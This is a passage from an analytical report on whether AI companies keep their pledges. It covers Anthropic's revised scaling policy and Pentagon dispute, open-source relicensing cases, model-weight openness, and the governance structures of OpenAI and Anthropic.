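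Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the method penalises companies with open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. Axios also noted that several of the experts share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, which may have made them grade more harshly than another panel would have.

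The grades reflect how safely a company operates, not whether it keeps its promises. DeepSeek failed even though it had never published a safety framework to break. Anthropic came first even though the panel criticised it for weakening a commitment. The index's more useful finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

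### Safety pledges under pressure

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version without that commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. It also kept its existing protections and promised to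 publish risk reports on its models every three to six months.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, instead emphasized that he thought the old policy was badly designed. It would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed hackers within about two years, which he considered impossible without a pause that might last years. He also thought the prospect of such demanding requirements was distorting the company's risk assessments. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

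New circumstances do not easily explain this reversal. METR, which evaluates AI models, had worked with Karnofsky on the idea behind these policies in 2023, and its first article on the subject discussed what to do if less careful companies rushed ahead. Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which one company paused and others raced ahead, had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the commitment before it had to choose whether to pause and risk falling behind. The policy had still changed what the company did. Karnofsky credits it with making Claude much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

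In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use its decision as an excuse. They thought it could have made less demanding commitments that didn't depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they preferred an honest change to a promise it wouldn't keep. The Future of Life Institute's panel, however, urged Anthropic to restore the commitment.

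Even the date of this reversal depends on what counts as a reversal. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund explain that the second version, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections. The original commitment lasted 13 months if that change counts as the reversal, and 29 months if it doesn't.

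Smaller changes make the record even harder to score. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had once finished a round of safety tests three days late. In May 2025, it brought stronger safeguards into force and narrowed the range of insiders its security had to protect against. In April 2026, it strengthened outside scrutiny by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to approve external reviewers. A rule that counts every missed deadline as a reversal would give the three-day delay the same weight as the loss of the pause commitment.

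Google's pledge on weapons lasted longer, at six years and eight months. In 2018, after employees protested its work on a Pentagon project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. Its executives cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead in developing it.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved from banning military uses to seeking defence work between 2024 and 2026. These reversals do not work well as separate cases in a rate, because the companies compete with one another and were pursuing the same customer.

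### A pledge that Anthropic kept at a cost

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it refused to give up two of its remaining limits on military use, the bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's weaker safety policy took effect, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court ruling.

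Anthropic refused. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), but it is suing over the loss and so has reason to give a high figure. On 5 March, when he had more reason to reassure customers, Amodei said the vast majority of them were unaffected (*Where things stand with the Department of War*, 2026). Still, losing the Pentagon as a customer was clearly expensive, and Anthropic could have avoided it by changing a few words in a contract.

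The litigation continues. In August, a judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case.

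The limits Anthropic defended were narrow. The Future of Life Institute's panel criticised the company over a reported link between Claude and a US strike on a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that a human had made the final decision, so the use did not cross Anthropic's limits. Anyone who took the ban on autonomous weapons to mean that Claude would have no part in choosing targets expected more than Anthropic had promised.

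Within a few days, the same company dropped one pledge and kept another even though keeping it did the company considerable harm. A single score for its trustworthiness would hide that difference. The two prohibitions it kept were specific and already part of its terms, and giving in would have been an obvious public retreat. The pause commitment it dropped was vaguer and could have stopped its main business for years.

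### How far these rates apply to users

The emissions figures are a poor guide to how long a policy such as an advertising ban will last, because a firm only has to reach an emissions target once, by a fixed date, but has to keep advertisements out of its product every year. The study is more relevant to promises users can't check, such as those about how a company handles stored chats, because they can disappear as quietly as emissions targets.

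The record on safety pledges probably overstates the risk that companies will weaken most policies that benefit users. Safety pledges mainly protect the public, so a company that weakens one may lose few customers. Keeping a pledge to pause development could also cost far more than keeping a free tier or a limit on data use. The risk should be lowest for paying businesses, which AI companies have usually treated better than consumers.

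The older platforms are the closest comparison because their promises were to users and developers. The five-year survival chances of 54% and 71% both come from hand-picked lists, so a sensible starting estimate for five years is between a half and three-quarters. The same rates give a one-year chance of roughly 88% to 94%. A new owner or a shortage of cash justifies an estimate below that range, and a licence the company can't revoke justifies one well above it.

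## Checking whether a licence binds the company

An irrevocable licence deserves more confidence than a promise, but only for what it covers, which is normally one released version. The Apache 2.0 licence, for example, gives everyone who receives a copy of the software a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to use, change and share it, provided they keep the required notices. The common MIT and BSD licences don't contain the word "irrevocable". Lawyers generally expect them to last too, though courts have rarely ruled on this.

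These licences don't oblige the company to release another version, or to use the same terms if it does.

### Who can close the next version

Apache 2.0, MIT and BSD are permissive licences, which let people use the code in closed products. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same licence. A company that owns all the copyright in a copyleft program isn't bound by this requirement, because it needs no licence to use its own code. It can release the next version on whatever terms it likes.

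If outsiders have written part of the program, the company needs their permission to change the licence. Many companies get it in advance by asking contributors to sign an agreement that transfers their copyright or grants the company a very broad licence. According to *Elasticsearch does not belong to Elastic* (DeVault, 2021), the 1,573 contributors to the search engine Elasticsearch kept their copyright but let the company Elastic distribute their work without restriction, which was all the permission it needed. If the code is under a permissive licence, the company may not need a separate agreement. Contributors to the database Redis, for example, had submitted their work under the BSD licence, which allowed anyone to include it in a product with stricter terms.

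Copyleft code with many owners is much harder to close. Thousands of people and companies own parts of the Linux kernel, which is under the GPL. Anyone who wanted to close it would have to get their agreement or rewrite their code.

Ownership seems to matter more than the type of licence. *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) examined 131 million projects and found that those with copyleft licences were more likely to keep them. But most of those projects presumably had no company that stood to gain from changing the licence. *Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026) studied 105 widely used data and AI tools. Among those controlled by a single company, about 39% of the permissive projects and 40% of the copyleft ones had a setback for users between 2018 and May 2026, such as a stricter licence or the loss of a free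 feature.

### Four companies that relicensed

The best-known cases involve companies that gave away software and sold related services. These companies complained that competitors, especially Amazon's cloud business AWS, were selling the same software without contributing enough to its development.

| Software | Change of licence | Lasting fork | Return to an open licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | AGPL to SSPL, October 2018 | None | None |
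| Elasticsearch | Apache 2.0 to SSPL or Elastic License, February 2021 | OpenSearch, April 2021 | AGPL added as an option, announced August 2024 |
| HashiCorp's Terraform, which sets up cloud systems | Mozilla Public License to BSL, August 2023 | OpenTofu, August 2023 | None |
| Redis | BSD to SSPL or Redis's own licence, March 2024 | Valkey, March 2024 | AGPL added as an option, May 2025 |

The AGPL is a copyleft licence that also covers people who run a modified version as an online service. The SSPL goes further and requires anyone who sells the software as a service to publish the whole service's code, which cloud companies are unwilling to do. The BSL lets people read the code but restricts commercial use, and *Open Source at a Crossroads* (2025) explains that it turns into an open licence after four years at most. The first BSL version of Terraform came out in October 2023, so it should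 become open in October 2027.

Two of the companies had promised not to change their licences. In April 2018, Elastic wrote that it had not changed the licence of its Apache-licensed code, "and we never will". AWS's *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* quoted this promise against Elastic less than three years later, and reported that Elastic had since added a footnote saying "circumstances have changed". In August 2018, Redis (2018) announced that its licence "will always remain BSD", but changed it five years and seven months later.

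The licences remained binding after the companies broke their promises. AWS started OpenSearch from Elasticsearch 7.10, the last version under Apache 2.0, and Elastic could not stop it. Valkey likewise began from the last Redis release under BSD. Users who disliked the new terms could switch to a fork within weeks or months, although they had to do the migration work.

The licence changes hurt the original projects more where outsiders had been writing much of the code. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, found that employees of Elastic and HashiCorp wrote more than 90% of the new code in Elasticsearch and Terraform before the change, so those projects had few outsiders to lose. Redis relied on outsiders much more. In the year before its licence change, 12 regular contributors from other organisations made 54% of the changes to the code, and Redis's own regular contributors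 made 28%. In the six months after the licence change, no outsider made five or more changes to the code. Eighteen of Valkey's 29 regular contributors in its first six months had worked on Redis. OpenTofu managed even though none of its 31 regular contributors had worked on Terraform.

There is little sign that relicensing made the companies richer. RedMonk's *Software licensing changes and their impact on financial outcomes* (2024) looked at MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent (which had relicensed some of its tools). Their revenue kept growing after the change, but no faster than before. The effect on their market values was mixed, with MongoDB's soaring and HashiCorp's falling. RedMonk, an analyst firm that counts three of the four as clients, pointed out that nobody knows how they would have done without the change, since growth might have slowed if Amazon had kept taking their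 customers.

Elastic and Redis both say that relicensing worked. When Elastic announced its return to an open licence, its founder, Shay Banon, wrote that the company had expected a fork and that Amazon was now fully invested in its own version. Redis's chief executive, Trollope (2025), made the same argument in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, but admitted that relicensing had hurt relations with the community. Both companies benefit from describing the return as part of a successful plan rather than a response to losing users, and we can't tell from their public statements which it was.

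Neither company restored its original permissive licence. Many businesses that were happy with a permissive licence won't use AGPL software, and Redis gave this as a reason for dropping the AGPL from its add-ons in 2018. Both companies could also change their terms again, a risk that the database entrepreneur Peter Zaitsev raised in ITPro's *Elastic returns to open source but can it regain the community's trust*.

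### Giving the project to someone else

A company can make relicensing much harder by handing its project to an independent foundation. Of the 50 venture-funded projects in Dmitrenko's sample that a single company controlled, 23 (46%) had a setback in just over eight years. Among 40 foundation-governed projects without venture capital, only one did.

The 46% figure is equivalent to about 0.07 setbacks per project per year, which gives a project a 69% chance of avoiding a setback for five years. That is within the range of one half to three-quarters estimated from the older platforms. The 69% is probably a little too high, because some projects started after 2018 and had less time to have a setback. On the other hand, Dmitrenko added two projects, Mem0 and Zep, partly because they were prominent in recent research, and both had already had setbacks. The gap between the two groups is too wide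 for such choices to explain, but it may partly exist because foundations attract projects whose owners never meant to close them.

Synadia gave NATS, a messaging system, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. In April 2025, it proposed to withdraw the project and release future versions under the BSL. Synadia argued that it and its predecessor had paid for about 97% of the work on the NATS server and that it needed to make money from it. Under the settlement CNCF (2025) describes, NATS stayed under Apache 2.0 and Synadia agreed to hand over its two trademark registrations. Synadia may still build a closed version, but only under a new name.

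Foundations protect a project's licence better than they protect the other things users rely on, such as free stable releases. Linkerd, a tool for managing network traffic, also belongs to the CNCF, but one company, Buoyant, employs all its main developers. In February 2024, Buoyant stopped publishing free stable releases and offered them only in its commercial product. The source code is still under Apache 2.0, so users can prepare their own stable releases if they have the staff.

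### Two disputes over terms that people thought were permanent

In 2000, Wizards of the Coast, which publishes Dungeons & Dragons, released many of the game's rules under its Open Game License. Other publishers built businesses on it. The licence was "perpetual" but not expressly irrevocable, and it let people use any "authorized" version. Wizards had told publishers that if it changed the licence, they could keep using an earlier version.

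A draft of a new licence, leaked in January 2023, declared the old version no longer authorised and demanded a 25% royalty on annual revenue above $750,000. Lawyers disagreed about whether Wizards could do this. No court decided the question, because Wizards backed down before the end of the month, after fans cancelled subscriptions and publishers began writing a replacement licence. It left the old licence in place and released the core rules under a Creative Commons licence that it can't revoke. Publishers ended up with stronger rights than before, but for three weeks they didn't know whether they could sell their next books.

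Unity, which makes software for building video games, faced fewer obstacles to changing its terms because they were an ordinary contract. In 2019, after an earlier dispute, it told developers that they could stay on the terms that came with their version of the software. It later removed that assurance from its terms. In September 2023, it announced a fee of up to 20 cents each time someone installed a successful game, starting in January and covering games already on sale. Ten days later, after developers threatened to leave, it limited the fee to games made with future versions. It cancelled the fee in September 2024 and raised subscription prices instead.

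Unity's customers couldn't easily move half-finished games to another company's software. They still won, partly because they could choose a competitor for their next game.

### How open AI developers have stayed

When OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. In January 2016, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in a private email that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building advanced AI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said publicly that safety concerns would probably reduce what it published.

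In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and released it in stages over nine months. It never released the weights of GPT-3, which it offered through a paid API from June 2020. With GPT-4, in 2023, it stopped disclosing even the model's size. In August 2025, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under Apache 2.0, but kept its strongest models closed.

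The 2015 statement encouraged publication but didn't promise the release of any particular model, so OpenAI didn't break it outright by keeping GPT-3 closed. The statement was still a poor guide to what OpenAI would do five years later, and the 2018 charter was a better one.

Meta has changed direction more often. It gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, then let most businesses use Llama 2 that July. In April 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said in an interview that Meta might keep a model closed if releasing it would be irresponsible. Three months later, he published a long argument for open models, saying that Meta didn't depend on selling access to them and didn't want to depend on a competitor's. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from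 the company's earlier strategy. That day, Zuckerberg said that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

When Meta released its small open model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August, it also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*). eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that the weights would follow "in the coming weeks". Meta released them just over nine weeks after the promise, as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms is the promised model. But Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open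 weight model Muse Spark Open*.

Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If so, Meta may become less open if it succeeds. The software researcher Dirk Riehle, whom Foster quotes, similarly argued that software companies tend to abandon open licences once they need the goodwill less.

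Other developers have also mixed open and closed releases:

- xAI released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0 in March 2024. In February 2025, Elon Musk said Grok 2 would follow within a few months, once Grok 3 was stable. The weights of Grok 2.5 came out that August, under a custom licence that forbids using them to train other companies' models.
- Mistral made its name with Apache-licensed models, then kept Mistral Large closed in February 2024 and released its successor's weights for research only. It returned to Apache 2.0 for Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.
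- DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025, and two months later moved its V3 model from a custom licence to MIT. Alibaba put its Qwen 3 models under Apache 2.0 in April 2025 but kept the larger Qwen3-Max closed. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has a nearly standard MIT licence that requires very large products to display the model's name.

DeepSeek's change made its terms more generous, so custom licences don't always become stricter. But each of these developers chose its terms one model at a time, and a company's reputation for openness is weak evidence of what licence its next model will have.

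### Weights, data and custom terms

Models called "open" differ in what their developers release. Open weights don't show what the developer trained the model on, and few people could rebuild it even with that information, because training costs so much. Some developers also release the data, including the nonprofit Ai2 with its OLMo models, but OpenAI did not for gpt-oss and Meta did not for Llama.

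Llama's licences also show how a custom licence can limit use of the weights. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model had to ask for permission. Everyone has to avoid the uses Meta prohibits, and Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the rules. For some later models, including Llama 4, the licence excludes companies based in the European Union. Apache 2.0 has no such limits, and many lawyers have already read it. Users have to read a custom licence again for every model, and they should save a copy of any policy it refers to on the company's website.

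The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness more broadly. Its researchers, from Stanford and other universities, score AI companies on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information on topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the model.

| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 |

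The fall in scores after 2024 overstates the decline in transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced 55 of the 100 questions, made others stricter, left nine unchanged and added companies that had not taken part before. Much of the earlier rise came from companies giving the researchers information they hadn't previously published, and only seven companies sent in reports in 2025, compared with 14 the year before.

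The differences between companies are more informative, because the new questions applied to everyone. Amazon's score fell by only two points and Anthropic's by five, while OpenAI's fell by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the most transparent in 2023 and the least transparent in 2025. Some companies stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

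Releasing open weights did not guarantee a good score. Among the companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The eight companies with closed flagship models averaged slightly more than that second group, at about 35.

### What the user of a downloaded model keeps

Someone who has downloaded a model under Apache 2.0 can keep running it if the developer raises its prices, shuts its API or goes bankrupt. Nobody else can retire that copy, as OpenAI retired GPT-4o in ChatGPT, or quietly replace it with a cheaper model. Users who don't own suitable computers can pay another company to run the same weights, and many will have to for the largest models. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, so even when compressed to four bits per parameter, it takes up about 408 gigabytes. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The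 Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it can run on a high-end Apple desktop, though a business serving thousands of customers would need far more equipment.

The user has no right to updates or support. The model's knowledge gets older, and if someone finds a way around its safeguards, the developer may not fix it. Forks help less here than with ordinary software. Programmers kept Redis going as Valkey because they had all its source code, whereas people who download a model usually lack the data and computing power to train its successor. They can adapt the old model to new tasks, but if the developer keeps its next one closed, they will have to pay for access to it or switch to another developer's model. The released version therefore needs to be good enough for the job already.

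## Checking whether a charter or ownership structure binds the company

A licence sets out what people may do with the model they already have. Whether the company releases another open model or keeps its free tier depends on who runs it and what duties they have to anyone besides its investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written a public mission into their charters and given a separate body some power over their boards. Both companies present these arrangements as a reason to trust them.

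Four questions help to show how much such an arrangement is worth:

1. What exactly must the directors or trustees do?
2. Who can sue or remove them if they don't do it?
3. Who can change the rules, and by what vote?
4. Has the arrangement ever stopped the company from doing something profitable?

The last question is the hardest to answer for a young company, because its mission and business plan can go years without conflicting. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

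### Nonprofits, benefit corporations and purpose trusts

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must pursue its stated purpose. If they neglect it, the state attorney general can usually sue them on the public's behalf. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". These presumably include paying ChatGPT users, but they have no right to sue in the attorney general's place.

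The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public purpose. Users may well count as people materially affected, so directors are free to consider their interests. But the law doesn't specify how much weight those interests should get, and it gives users no claim against the directors.

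Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2m worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic is expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion when it lists, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. At that valuation, 2% would be $30bn, so the $2m threshold would apply. Listing would therefore make it much easier for a pension fund to sue, but it wouldn't help a subscriber. Even a stockholder with enough shares would struggle to win, because courts generally accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it.

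A company can also stop being a benefit corporation. Since 2020, Delaware has required only an ordinary majority of stockholders' votes to make this change, unless the company's charter requires more. Elon Musk's xAI, which was registered in Nevada, had dropped its benefit status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change in August 2025, citing state records, so for more than a year most users had no reason to know about it.

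Benefit status is most useful when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's high offer, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price. A sale matters to users because four of the ten reversals by older platforms followed a change of owner: two at Twitter and one each at WhatsApp and Oculus.

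A purpose trust holds property for a stated purpose instead of for named people. In 2022 the founder of the clothing company Patagonia and his family put all its voting shares into such a trust to stop later owners from abandoning its environmental aims. A purpose trust has no beneficiary who could complain to a court, so the trust agreement normally specifies who can enforce it. Under the 2023 design of Anthropic's trust, those who could enforce it were Anthropic itself and groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough.

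### OpenAI's nonprofit, from 2015 to 2024

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 so that it could work for humanity's benefit without having to make money. By 2019 it needed far more money than donors were giving, so it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

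The cap was loose to begin with, and OpenAI could change it. The Economist reported that OpenAI had altered its rules so that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that pace, a cap of 100 times the original investment would reach about 250 times after five years.

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody successfully disputed its right to dismiss him. But within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

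The employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86bn. But the board gave them almost no explanation, and the dispute was not clearly about profit. A board that had explained its reasons and found a credible replacement might have prevailed. The episode shows that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive does little if the staff will leave with him.

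In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and pay for charitable work in areas such as health and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to losing the nonprofit's oversight, and in May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. The two offices negotiated the details with OpenAI until late October.

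### What the attorneys general obtained

On 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI and agreed not to object to the restructuring. Delaware announced similar conditions the next day. The main terms were:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
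- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.
- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell its material assets.
- The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in its own rights.
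- The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year.

These terms are harder for OpenAI to drop than an ordinary corporate policy. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without California's written consent, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. But although the attorney general gets 21 days' notice of a proposed sale, they can't veto it and would have to persuade a court to stop it.

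The memorandum also lets the nonprofit give up control of the company. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to keep them. The nonprofit's directors are supposed to supervise the company, but when the restructuring took effect, all but one of them also sat on the company's board. OpenAI agreed to have, within a year, a second nonprofit director who isn't on the company's board, and to train the directors who sit on both boards in their conflicting duties.

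Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two campaign groups, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to the charity's mission. The reason for both judgements is clear from its comparison of the three structures:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposed in December 2024 | Agreed in October 2025 |
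|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Managed it | None beyond its shares | Appoints directors; can veto safety decisions |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Of the whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost none | Of the nonprofit's remaining powers and the signed terms |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Perhaps 9–19%; no profit above the caps | 26%, plus a right to more shares; no profit above the caps |

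The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130bn, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the nonprofit ended up better off, because OpenAI never disclosed the details of the profit caps. Those caps would have mattered most if OpenAI had become enormously profitable. The nonprofit gets extra shares only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this condition would tempt the nonprofit to favour speed when it should be cautious.

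Stockholders other than the nonprofit can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. That would be difficult while the nonprofit holds a quarter of the shares, but OpenAI could dilute the nonprofit's stake by issuing more shares.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it roughly $38m, sued it in 2024. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI breached when it became a business for private gain. OpenAI replied that it had made him no such promise and that he was trying to hinder a competitor of his own company, xAI. In March 2025, the judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, and called his trust claim a toss-up.

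The suit failed in May 2026 because Musk had brought it too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Unless an appeal revives the case, the attorneys general remain best placed to enforce OpenAI's mission.

The deadline is a problem for anyone relying on a founding statement, because a donor who waits to see where gradual changes lead may lose the right to object. OpenAI, for example, moved away from its early openness one model at a time.

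### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has always been a business, so no attorney general supervises it as a charity. It became a public benefit corporation whose purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests, but stockholders normally choose the directors and can replace those who give the mission too much weight. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* set out the company's solution, in which five people with no financial stake would choose a growing share of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the arrangement from the perspective of the lawyers who drafted it.

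Anthropic says directors chosen by the trust became a majority in April 2026. One of those four directors resigned in May, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

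The trust has also had vacancies. Trustees choose their successors. They own no shares in the company, as Anthropic (2026) explained when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. But Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's decisions. Still, a trustee who might later work for the company is less independent than one who can't, and a waiting period would deal with the problem.

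Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's October share-sale filing, sets out a new structure with five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
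| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The founders and the trust vote on different things. If the founders agree, they win any general vote and choose the directors that the trust doesn't. If most of them can't agree, their share follows the split among Class A holders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained that the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

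Anthropic says this design is needed to protect its mission from investors who want quick profits and from buyers who might misuse its technology. Its filing described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL. Once the founders' share is gone, the board will split into three groups elected in different years, which slows a hostile takeover. If the trust's share ever passed to someone with other aims, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit rules.

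Critics have mostly asked who can overrule the trust. The original design let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without its consent, but Anthropic didn't publish the details. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company hadn't shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A later LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, concluded that the charter of the time prevented Anthropic from taking away the trust's powers while the trust held its special stock. Loops agreed that the charter gave stockholders no way to override the trust, but suspected that the unpublished trust agreement gave them one.

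The trust's rules stayed secret until Anthropic's share sale. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described them as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits, which are listed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

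Doubts about the trust remained after the filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. Needing the employees' agreement does restrain the founders. But OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023, when their own shares were at stake, and Anthropic's employees also own stock.

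There is little public evidence on whether the trust has ever stopped Anthropic from doing something profitable. Anthropic gave up Pentagon business over its limits on military use, but Amodei defended that decision himself, so it doesn't show that the trust could impose such a decision on him. The trust also didn't prevent Anthropic from weakening its scaling policy in February, two months before the trust's directors became a majority of the board.

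### How older arrangements held up

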